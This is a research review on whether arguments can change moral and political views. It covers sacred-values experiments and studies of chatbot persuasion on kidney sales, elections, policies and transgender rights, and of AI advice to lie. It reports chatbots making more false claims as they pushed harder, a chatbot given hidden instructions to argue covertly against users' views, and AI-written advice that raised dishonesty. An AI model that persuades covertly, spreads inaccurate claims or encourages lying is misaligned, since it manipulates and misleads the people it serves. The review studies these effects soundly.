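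All the participants opposed compromise on the issues they were asked about, but only some, whom Ginges and colleagues call moral absolutists, ruled it out however great the benefit to their people. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers (on giving up land), 54% of the students (on Jerusalem and the right of refugees to return) and roughly 80% of the refugees (on the right of return).

Each person then reacted to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In the first version of one experiment with settlers, Israel gave up 99% of the West Bank and took in no refugees. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, Palestinians also gave up any claim to their right of return. That right was sacred to the Palestinians, but giving it up brought Israel no practical gain, since the deal already kept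 the refugees out.

The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who were not absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. It backfired among absolutists even in the two of the six experiments where the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity rather than money.

The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. It roughly halved the odds that the Palestinian students would feel intense anger and disgust, and the odds that refugees would feel joy at a suicide attack. Among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence by about three-quarters. But it did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work.

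Atran and Axelrod also interviewed leaders in the conflict for *Reframing Sacred Values* (2008). Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who said in 2006 that Israel should first apologise for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, and the two sides could then talk about negotiating over the right of return. A sacred value may therefore be negotiable in the right setting, even for people whom an offer of money would insult.

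These results are hard to convert into effect sizes because the article mostly gives graphs and one-tailed significance tests. Ginges and colleagues also could not assign people sacred values, so absolutists may have differed from the others in other ways. But they assigned the deals at random, so either the added benefits or chance caused the backlash. Chance is less likely because the same pattern appeared in both settlers and Palestinian students.

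### Refusing to sell an answer

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) looked for signs of sacred values in the brain. Their 43 American participants chose one statement from each pair of opposites, some trivial ("You are a dog person") and some serious ("You are willing to kill an innocent human being"). Participants could later earn money by signing a document that contradicted their choices.

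For each choice, a participant could name a price between $1 and $100 or refuse to sell. The participant then rolled two ten-sided dice to get a number up to 100. If the number was higher than the price, the choice sold for that many dollars, and the final payment was an average over all the choices. Someone who would accept $20 but asked for $60 would only miss sales they wanted, so participants had a reason to name their true price. On average they put a price on 59% of their choices, though one person priced only 8% and others priced all of them.

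Before they knew about any auction, 32 of the participants read the statements in a brain scanner. Two areas were more active for statements they later refused to sell. One of these was also more active when people later said they had decided by right and wrong, and other research links the second to recalling rules. Two areas associated with costs and benefits responded more to the statements that people put up for sale. Berns and colleagues conclude that people process sacred values as rules rather than by weighing costs and benefits.

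The scans are consistent with Baron and Spranca's theory but can't establish it, because the first two areas also do other things. Refusing to sign for $100 also doesn't prove that a value is beyond price, although Berns and colleagues point out that few people asked for anything close to $100. Six to fourteen months later, participants gave the same answer on 96% of the choices they had refused to sell, a significantly higher rate than for those they had been willing to sell. But nobody had argued with them in the meantime, and most people wouldn't change their minds about killing the innocent anyway.

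### From incentives to information

These studies of real conflicts and real payments all tested incentives, not arguments. An offer of money implies that the person might be bought, and that may be what causes the outrage. An argument need not imply this, and it can appeal to another value the person holds sacred, such as human life.

In *Sacred Values?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2015) tested whether information changed Americans' support for paying organ donors. Some of the 3,417 participants read about 500 words on the shortage of organs for transplant, the deaths and costs it causes, and several proposed remedies, including regulated payments to donors or their families. Support for such payments was 52% among those who had not read the text and 72% among those who had.

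To discourage people from giving the answer that sounded most respectable, the researchers never asked about payments directly. They showed some people a list of neutral statements and others the same list with one more statement, about payments, and asked only how many statements each person agreed with. The extra agreement in the second group gives the level of support:

share in favour = average count with the extra statement − average count without it

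If the two averages were 2.52 and 2.00, for example, 52% of people would support payments. The method hides each person's answer from the researchers, so people had little reason to claim a change of mind to please them. For the same reason, nobody can tell which people would have changed their minds, or whether any of them had held a sacred value.

In *Paying for Kidneys?*, the same team (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) later surveyed 2,666 Americans about paying kidney donors. Many supported or opposed payments regardless of how many extra transplants they would bring, but about 18% would switch to supporting them if the gain was large enough. Participants particularly disliked patients paying donors directly, which they thought unfair.

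Opposition to kidney payments therefore seems absolute for some people and conditional for others. An argument about lives saved should work mainly on people whose opposition is conditional.

### Four ways to argue for kidney sales

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, describes two experiments in which a chatbot argued for legal kidney sales. Sheen chose the topic partly for ethical reasons, since a successful chatbot would at least move people towards expert opinion. About 80% of economists supported legal sales in one survey, compared with 44% of the public in another.

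In the first experiment, 632 Americans rated a society in which people can legally buy and sell kidneys, from 1 (completely against) to 9 (completely for). Sheen randomly assigned them to one of four versions of GPT-3.5 or to a control group, whose members wrote a paragraph explaining their view. Those assigned to a chatbot stated their view, read its argument and could reply three times, in a conversation that took about four minutes. They rated kidney sales again the same day, then after one, seven and eighteen weeks.

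One chatbot used utilitarian arguments about lives saved, and another used deontological arguments about the right to control one's own body. A third appealed to emotion, and the fourth told a story. In Sheen's sample conversation, the story is about Leila, a young woman in a mountain village who needs a kidney and meets a traveller willing to sell his. GPT-3.5 did not keep the story consistent, and by the fourth message it had turned Leila from the patient into a voluntary donor.

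The table gives each group's change from its first rating, as Cohen's d. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The last row compares the change in all four chatbot groups with the change in the control group.

| | Same day | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.47* | 0.37* | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Deontological | 0.28* | 0.27* | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Emotional | 0.23* | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
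| Story | 0.52* | 0.34* | 0.22* | 0.24 |
| All four against control | 0.42* | 0.26* | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Two of these figures are not in the thesis. It gives no d for the story's same-day effect, so 0.52 was calculated from the test statistic. It reports 0.13 for the last comparison, but the published test implies about 0.18.

The values of d are also larger than the usual definition would give, because Sheen divided by the standard deviation of people's changes instead of the standard deviation of their attitudes. The average same-day shift was just under 0.6 points on the nine-point scale, and attitudes had a standard deviation of about 2.7, so the usual definition gives a d of about 0.2.

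All four styles worked on the day of the conversation, and none was reliably better than the others. The utilitarian chatbot moved people slightly further than the deontological one (0.65 points against 0.45, p = .23), though Sheen had expected the opposite. People who described themselves as intuitive did not respond better to emotion and stories, and those who described themselves as rational did not respond better to the other two styles.

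The styles may have been too similar. In the sample conversations, the deontological chatbot begins with personal liberty but then says that legal sales would relieve suffering and save lives. The utilitarian one mentions people's freedom to make decisions about their own bodies, and the emotional one dwells on patients who may never get a kidney. In Tetlock's terms, every chatbot presented the sale as a tragic trade-off, with a patient's life on the other side. We would expect Sheen's results if that framing softens refusals, but they can't confirm that it does, because no chatbot argued for kidney sales without mentioning the patients.

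### Whether the change lasted

Sheen concludes that conversation with an AI can change attitudes for weeks or even months. After eighteen weeks, the average among people who had talked to any of the chatbots had risen from 3.95 to 4.27, a small but significant increase (p = .012), while the control group's average had barely changed (3.61 to 3.57).

But when Sheen compared the groups directly, the chatbot groups had changed significantly more than the control group only on the same day and after one week. The differences after seven weeks (p = .20) and eighteen weeks (p = .15) were not significant.

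The eighteen-week result doesn't show that the effect had vanished, either. The two groups' changes differed by 0.36 points, with a rough 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as it was on the day. Only 350 people were left by then, too few to tell these possibilities apart. A combined analysis of all four time points found an overall effect of the chatbots, but it appears to treat each person's repeated answers as coming from different people, and the first two time points could account for most of the result.

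The thesis also reports that only the stories still worked after seven weeks, but the table gives little support for this. The story group's change at that point was 0.22, compared with 0.19 for the utilitarian group and 0.18 for the emotional one. The story group's result was barely significant (p = .045), and after eighteen weeks the utilitarian and story groups were level. These results provide very little evidence about which style to use for long-term persuasion.

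Dropouts add to the uncertainty. Judging from the published tests, about 61% of the control group was still answering at eighteen weeks, compared with 54% of the people who had talked to a chatbot and 46% of the utilitarian group. If people annoyed by the chatbot were more likely to leave, the averages for those who stayed would overstate its persuasiveness.

The evidence for the one-week effect is stronger, and the effect is a fair result for a four-minute conversation with a model that was already old in 2025. Lyu's participants also still showed the influence of their chatbots after two weeks, although they had discussed 20 dilemmas rather than one policy.

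### Kidneys compared with free trade

The second experiment used GPT-4o and had 867 American participants. Some discussed kidney sales, and others discussed a new topic, free trade agreements, which few people would call sacred. This time the chatbots also told people either that their own party supported the policy or that the other party opposed it.

Sheen predicted that people would be easier to persuade about kidney sales than about lower tariffs, because they would have thought less about kidney sales. The theory of sacred values suggests the opposite, at least if participants held a sacred value against selling organs. The chatbots moved people by the same amount on both topics (d = 0.27 on the day). A rough interval for the difference rules out anything much larger than d = 0.2 in either direction, so kidney sales were not much harder to argue for than lower tariffs.

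The party cues complicate this comparison because they could have had different effects on the two topics. For example, a message that the other party opposes free trade might sway people who would have ignored the economic argument.

The follow-up also gives only weak evidence that the change lasted. A week later, people who had talked to a chatbot were still significantly more favourable than at the start, on both topics. But the control group had changed a little too (p = .08), and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant (d = 0.13, p = .10). Sheen nevertheless describes every type of argument as persuasive in the long term. People who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed slightly more (r = 0.12), but those who could accurately repeat one of its arguments had not changed more.

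### Whether kidney sales were sacred to these people

Sheen did not ask whether participants would refuse to allow kidney sales however great the benefit. The ratings suggest that many would not have refused. The mean was below the midpoint, but the standard deviation was 2.7 on a nine-point scale, so opinions varied widely and a good number of people were in favour from the start.

The objections people raise to organ markets could often be answered. According to the blog post *Tetlock and Taboo*, 90% of people in Tetlock's surveys opposed markets in organs and adoption. Their main complaints were that the rich would get the organs and babies, that desperation would drive the poor to sell, and that there might be other solutions. Sheen's chatbots answered the second complaint by promising regulation, fair payment and counselling for sellers. But if people give such reasons only because the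 sale already feels wrong to them, as Haidt would expect, better regulation would not satisfy them. When the user in Sheen's sample conversation eventually says that the whole idea "just seems immoral and inhumane", the chatbots respond mostly with more about safeguards, freedom and lives saved.

The average rating can rise even if many people never change theirs. If a third of Sheen's participants objected absolutely and kept their first rating, the other two-thirds would have needed to move by only about 0.85 points each to produce the same result. The average might still have risen even if some absolutists had become more hostile, as the settlers and students did when Ginges and colleagues added money to the deal. So the thesis shows that argument can give people a somewhat more favorable view of a trade that many find repugnant, but it doesn't show whether anyone gave up a sacred value.

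Baron and Leshner's question would help settle this. Researchers could ask people whether kidney sales are unacceptable no matter how great the benefits, randomly assign both those who say yes and those who say no to a chatbot or a control group, and ask again at the end. They could also compare a chatbot that keeps adding benefits, such as higher payments and lower taxes, with one that talks only about patients who will die without a kidney. If the research on incentives carries over to arguments, the first should make absolutists angrier and the second might persuade them.

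## Party loyalties and policy views

Sheen's chatbots shifted opinions about as far on kidney sales as on free trade, although kidney sales repel far more people. Party loyalties might be harder to shift than either, because loyal partisans have a reason to resist even a good argument if it helps the other side. Some political views involve morality more than others. Researchers have now had chatbots argue about candidates, policies such as a higher minimum wage, and the rights a group of people should have, with far larger samples than in most of the work on dilemmas.

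### Candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on voters' support for candidates in three countries. More than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful, rely on facts and tailor its arguments to the person's political preferences. They then ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland around the 2025 national elections there. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

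*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for a candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, more than the average political advertisement does. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The table shows how many percentage points higher each candidate's support was among people whose chatbot backed that candidate than among people whose chatbot backed the rival, with 95% intervals in brackets.

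| Country | Candidate | Difference in intended votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 [1.8, 4.4] |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 [1.0, 3.4] |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 [5.1, 11.8] |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 [6.7, 12.9] |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 [4.5, 14.4] |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 [2.2, 10.3] |

Each figure in the table combines the effects of two chatbots arguing opposite sides, so a single chatbot had a smaller effect than the figure. When Lin and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the conversation, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the Harris vote by 2.1 points and the pro-Trump chatbot raised the Trump vote by 1.4.

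Americans may have moved less than Canadians and Poles because they already knew a lot about Trump and had firm opinions of both candidates. The three countries differ in many other ways, but a fourth experiment supports this explanation. In Massachusetts, chatbots moved voters' opinions on an upcoming ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points out of 100. Probably few voters had a settled view of psychedelics policy, and even fewer had one based on party loyalty.

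The chatbots were better at winning over a candidate's opponents than at raising support among people who already favoured the candidate. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* puts the American shift at nearly four points and gives the example of Trump supporters who came to see Harris more favourably. Party loyalty could still be strong despite this difference. Someone who already rates their candidate at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points, while an opponent can rise much further. An opponent who moves four points usually still intends to vote the same way.

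Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and Harris supporters rated theirs 2.4 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot. Talking to the rival's chatbot had no significant effect on either group. The increases were small partly because at least half of each group had already rated their likelihood at 100%.

About a third of the effect on candidate preference remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai report that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success among 27 strategies the chatbots used. In Canada, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. Those chatbots raised intended votes for Pierre Poilievre by 2.5 points, compared with 7.2 points for chatbots without the restriction. The restriction made no significant difference to the results for Mark Carney or for either candidate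 in Poland. In all three countries, chatbots that backed the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those that backed the opponent.

### Policies

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

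The average chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points, or 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at first. This was far more than Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved support for candidates, but the two teams used different populations, models and control groups. The choice of issues also made opinions easier to move, since few of them can have mattered to participants as much as a presidential election. For the first set of conversations, the researchers picked ten stances with moderate public support, which left room for opinions to shift, and for the longer list they removed topics that named individual people.

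Because the experiments varied so many features of the chatbots, they can show which ones matter:

| Change to the chatbot | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Newer training by the developer (two versions of GPT-4o) | 3.5 |
| Selecting the reply predicted to persuade most (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 |
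| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

The second and third rows are forms of post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from its main body of text. For the third row, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's opinions. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method made a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o released in August 2024.

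Personalization added little even when the chatbot had a person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts about their background and politics. This suggests the same arguments work on most people. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for conversation either, but Hackenburg's experiments were much larger and could detect smaller differences.

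Most of the successful changes increased information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Chatbots told to provide evidence made the most claims and were the most persuasive, while those told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible.

Chatbots that made more claims also made more false ones. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to provide evidence. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining every persuasive feature would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

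The falsehoods themselves may not have persuaded anyone. David Rand, who worked on both Hackenburg's study and Lin's, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims.

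### Differences between models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The experiments used two American policy disputes, whether to raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether to let immigrants who are in the country illegally pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. The study counted how many people took the chatbot's side instead of averaging ratings, so its percentage-point results come closer to measuring how many people reversed their judgment.

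In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for the lower college fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a short campaign video. In the second, every chatbot argued against the participant's stated view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 19 points, followed by GPT-5 (16), Gemini 3 (15) and Grok 4 (12). The sizes of these effects are uncertain because results varied widely between issues and sides, but Claude came first and Grok last on both issues. Newer models have since replaced all four.

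The effects were roughly twice as large when the chatbot argued for the position associated with Democrats as when it argued for the Republican one. Each participant heard the case against their own view, so the two groups started with different opinions, and one group may have been easier to persuade on these issues. The difference is therefore not necessarily a sign of bias in the models.

Chen and colleagues could not confirm that telling chatbots to provide evidence generally makes them more persuasive. The instructions seemed to help Claude and Grok but roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20 points to 11. In their analysis of 4,790 conversations, explicit sources and numbers had no detectable link to persuasion, while calls to action, such as suggesting a petition to sign, had the strongest link. But a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person already seems to agree, so the call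 to action could be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the role of information in another way, by comparing AI with people who persuade others competitively or professionally. British participants discussed one of ten policies by text with either an AI or a human. The AI and the humans argued about the same policies, which elite debaters had chosen as the ones they could argue best. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

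| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they made about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount. The AI also raised more money for charity than canvassers did.

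The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, and these ratings fell almost twice as far as their rating of how well it understood them.

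So the AI's advantage came from how much it could write, and probably from how many claims that allowed it to make. Across the experiment's human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. But people may not have weighed each claim, and may instead have taken the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, much as Landes and colleagues suggest that people accept advice that seems good enough. They were poor at spotting errors, since how much they thought the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (r = 0.05).

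Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different human groups. Most of the change was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the earlier policy experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month.

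### Transgender rights and moral reframing

Most of the policies above raise practical as well as moral questions, but many people see the rights of a minority as mainly a moral matter. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to a conversation with GPT-4o in favour of transgender rights or to no conversation. They ran the experiment in November 2024, when the election had made the issue especially prominent.

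The chatbot used moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of values the listener already holds. This technique builds on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Progressives tend to emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives often give more weight to the other three. Participants first completed a questionnaire about these concerns, and GPT-4o received the results. For someone who valued authority, it might cite medical associations' guidelines. For someone who valued loyalty, it might talk about families who stood by a transgender relative, and for someone who valued purity, it might talk about religious teachings on human dignity.

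Immediately afterwards, people who had talked to the chatbot felt 4 to 5 points warmer towards transgender people on a scale from 0 to 100. They also agreed more with statements about equal rights, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and were more willing to do things like sign a petition, by about 0.25 standard deviations. These effects are small by the usual convention, and they may be overstated. About 12% of those assigned to the chatbot dropped out before answering the final questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group, and people hostile to the chatbot's message may have been more likely to leave. All the effects remained significant after standard corrections for dropout, but only the increase in willingness to act remained significant under the worst-case assumptions.

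Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the effects had faded considerably after a week. This seems right for two of the measures. In their most heavily adjusted analysis, the effect on warmth fell from 3.9 points to 1.7, and the effect on willingness to act fell from 0.23 to 0.04. But the effect on agreement with equal rights hardly changed, going from 0.088 to 0.087. It lost statistical significance because fewer than half of the participants came back, which made the estimate much less precise. The effect on the most plainly moral measure may therefore have been the smallest and the most lasting, although the second estimate is also compatible with no lasting effect.

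We also can't tell whether the reframing helped, because all the chatbots used it and no group heard an ordinary argument. In practice, GPT-4o relied most heavily on fairness in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever the participant's priorities. Its two main themes matched the participant's top two values in only 36% of conversations. People's feelings became warmer where the match was closer, but the closeness of the match wasn't assigned at random, so it may not have caused the change.

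People who cared most about purity, loyalty or authority changed their views on equal rights less than others did. This may be because the chatbot kept talking to them about fairness, or because their objections were harder to answer whatever values it appealed to. Hackenburg's policy experiments compared moral reframing with a basic instruction to persuade and found reframing less persuasive, but most of those issues were less moral than this one. A fair test would use a moral issue and randomly assign people to hear arguments based on their own values, on someone else's values, or only on practical consequences.

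### Weakening a view without reversing it

Argument might also make people less sure of their position without changing it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked with GPT-4. In some conversations, GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken the person's stated view on an issue such as housing, immigration or economic policy, while a control group discussed something non-political. Attempts to weaken people's views lowered their confidence for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect.

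Part of the reason may be that confident people can't become much more confident, as with voters who were already certain to vote. In Tamura's experiment, people who were less confident about the switch dilemma were more likely to change sides after a counterargument, so a chatbot that lowers someone's confidence without changing their view might still make the next argument more effective. Nobody seems to have tested this with political views. Confidence also differs from moral conviction, because someone can be unsure whether immigration should rise while being certain that the question is a moral one.

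### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, researchers arranged a conversation about politics. In Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 3,160 registered voters instead used a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a service like ChatGPT and gave people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could do this only when the subject came up naturally, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences.

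The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, this would be a shift of about 1 percentage point for the covert argument (95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7) and 21 points for the open conversation (16.9 to 24.9).

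The obvious explanation is that the covert argument rarely reached anyone. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this figure gives an estimate for the people the argument actually reached:

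0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This doubles the effect but still leaves it at about a fifth of the open conversation's. Most of the gap must have another cause.

The covert message was much weaker. In a typical covert conversation where basic income came up, the sentences that named it totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and they were an aside in a discussion of something else. Repetition did not make up for this. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but their views changed no more than other people's did.

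A separate test suggests that having a whole conversation on the subject matters a good deal. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it positively or to give a balanced view. The positive version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. As in the main experiment, the instructions were hidden from participants, but this time social media was the subject of the conversation. Because the test used a different topic and comparison group, we can't say exactly how much of the gap is explained by having the whole conversation on the subject.

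Timing probably contributed too. People rated basic income immediately after the open conversation, but they might have read the covert arguments weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the covert argument within a day of the final survey, its effect was 0.10, or about 0.14 among those who received it. However, these people were not a random group, and the effect was smaller when the researchers included openings from the whole final week.

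The open conversation's effect may also have faded quickly. If it had faded as fast as Hackenburg's policy effects, 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would have remained after a month. Velez and colleagues planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The tenfold gap is therefore between a fresh effect and a partly faded one, and it would probably be smaller if both were measured after the same delay.

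Finally, people who have just heard an open argument may give the answer they think the researchers want. This could account for some of the 21 points, but it can't explain the whole effect, since effects in other experiments lasted for months.

The covert chatbot could have pushed harder. Even with this restrained version, people were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company might also get better results by training a model to persuade instead of just adding instructions.

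Covert persuasion would have even fewer openings on moral issues. On the service, 1.8% of conversations were about economic problems and 0.04% were about abortion. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. But when someone asks a chatbot directly about a moral question, the chatbot doesn't need an opening, and the open conversation is the better guide.

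### Facts or values

People can change their political views without changing their morals. Suppose Dana believes the government should put the lowest-paid workers first, and she opposes a $15 minimum wage because she thinks many of them would lose their jobs. A chatbot convinces her that few jobs would disappear, and she now supports the policy, still believing that the government should put those workers first.

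People changed their views more when they heard more checkable claims, which are mostly about facts. This suggests that much of the change in these experiments came from new factual beliefs. It may also explain why party loyalty limited persuasion less than one might expect. A Democrat can accept a new fact about the minimum wage without accepting anything about Republicans, but would find it harder to accept that Trump would make a better president.

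Facts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Chatbots that avoided evidence still won some votes in Canada. In Chen's experiments, chatbots that weren't told to provide evidence relied more on moral appeals than those that were, and were about as persuasive overall. Moral reframing could also change someone's view by leading her to apply a value she already holds, without changing her values or factual beliefs. For example, someone who says everyone deserves equal treatment may not have been thinking of transgender people.

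These experiments can't distinguish between the possibilities, because none measured people's factual beliefs, values and policy views before and after the same argument. Even the statements about transgender rights don't settle the question, because GPT-4o combined appeals to fairness with facts about discrimination and mental health. Lyu and colleagues' evidence on policy views is indirect and doesn't settle it either.

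Researchers could learn more by asking conditional questions. Before and after the conversation, Dana could say whether she would support a $15 minimum wage if it eliminated no jobs, and whether she would if it eliminated a million. If her answers stayed the same while her estimate of the job losses fell, the chatbot had changed her beliefs about the facts. If she became willing to accept more job losses for higher pay, it had changed how she weighed the two. Velez and colleagues' data may already contain part of an answer. One of their three questions asked whether every citizen should be guaranteed enough income to live on, which is nearly a pure statement of value, while another asked about a specific monthly payment. If the open conversation moved the second answer much further than the first, that would suggest that people had mostly reconsidered the policy and kept the principle.

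## Honesty and giving: when conduct is measured

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure what people say, such as whether they support a $15 minimum wage, so they can't show whether people would act differently when money is at stake. A few experiments have measured conduct, mostly by giving people a chance to lie for profit or to give money away.

### Advice to lie about a die roll

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), participants rolled a die in private and reported the number. Reporting a 1 earned £0.50, a 2 earned £1, and so on up to £3 for a 6, though only one participant in ten, chosen at random, was paid. Nobody could check the rolls, so the researchers could not tell who lied. But honest reports from a large group should average about 3.5, so a clearly higher average means that some people lied. According to earlier research, people who lie in this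 task are also more likely to dodge fares on public transport.

Most of the 1,817 participants first read a short text advising them either to report honestly or to lie. Other people wrote some of these texts and could earn a bonus if a reader followed their advice. GPT-J, an early open language model that the researchers had trained on the human texts, wrote the rest. A control group read no advice. The table shows the results for people who knew only that their advice was equally likely to come from an AI or a person.

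| | Average report | Share reporting a 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if everyone is honest | 3.50 | 16.7% |
| No advice | 3.99 | 20.7% |
| AI advice to be honest | 4.01 | 21.9% |
| Human advice to be honest | 3.93 | 19.3% |
| AI advice to lie | 4.60 | 32.4% |
| Human advice to lie | 4.59 | 38.9% |

The AI's advice to lie raised the average report by 0.61 (about d = 0.42), while its advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Based on the share of sixes reported, about 5% of people who rolled a lower number claimed a 6 without advice, compared with about 19% after the AI advised them to lie.

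Telling people that an AI had written the advice to lie made no difference. Those who were told reported an average of 4.62. The others could not tell who had written their advice, since 401 of 803 guessed correctly, about what random guessing would produce.

It is tempting to conclude that people are easier to corrupt than to improve, but advice to be honest had much less room to work. Without advice, the average was only 0.49 above the honest level and about 2 points below the maximum. Advice to lie closed 30% of the gap to the maximum:

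0.61 ÷ (6 − 3.99) ≈ 0.30

If advice to be honest had closed 30% of its own gap, the average would have fallen by 0.15. The 95% interval for the AI's honest advice runs from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 0.31, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. Combining all four groups that read honest advice narrows the interval only a little. So although the experiment shows that advice to lie works, it leaves open whether advice to be honest does too.

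Leib and colleagues also asked people how justifiable and how appropriate it was to report a higher number than they had rolled. Among people who knew who had written their advice, those advised to lie rated this as more justifiable than those advised to be honest did (41 versus 28 out of 100) and somewhat more appropriate (34 versus 26). On average, then, even those advised to lie considered it fairly inappropriate. People answered these questions after reporting their roll, so the advice may have changed their judgment and led them to lie, or they may have lied first and then looked for an excuse.

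GPT-J was far weaker than current chatbots, and its advice was at most 100 words long. A conversation with a current model could have a larger effect in either direction.

### Letting a machine do the lying

People may also become less honest without hearing any argument for dishonesty. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned a cent for each point reported. Among those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. The visible rolls probably helped, since people tend to lie less in this version than when they roll a die in private.

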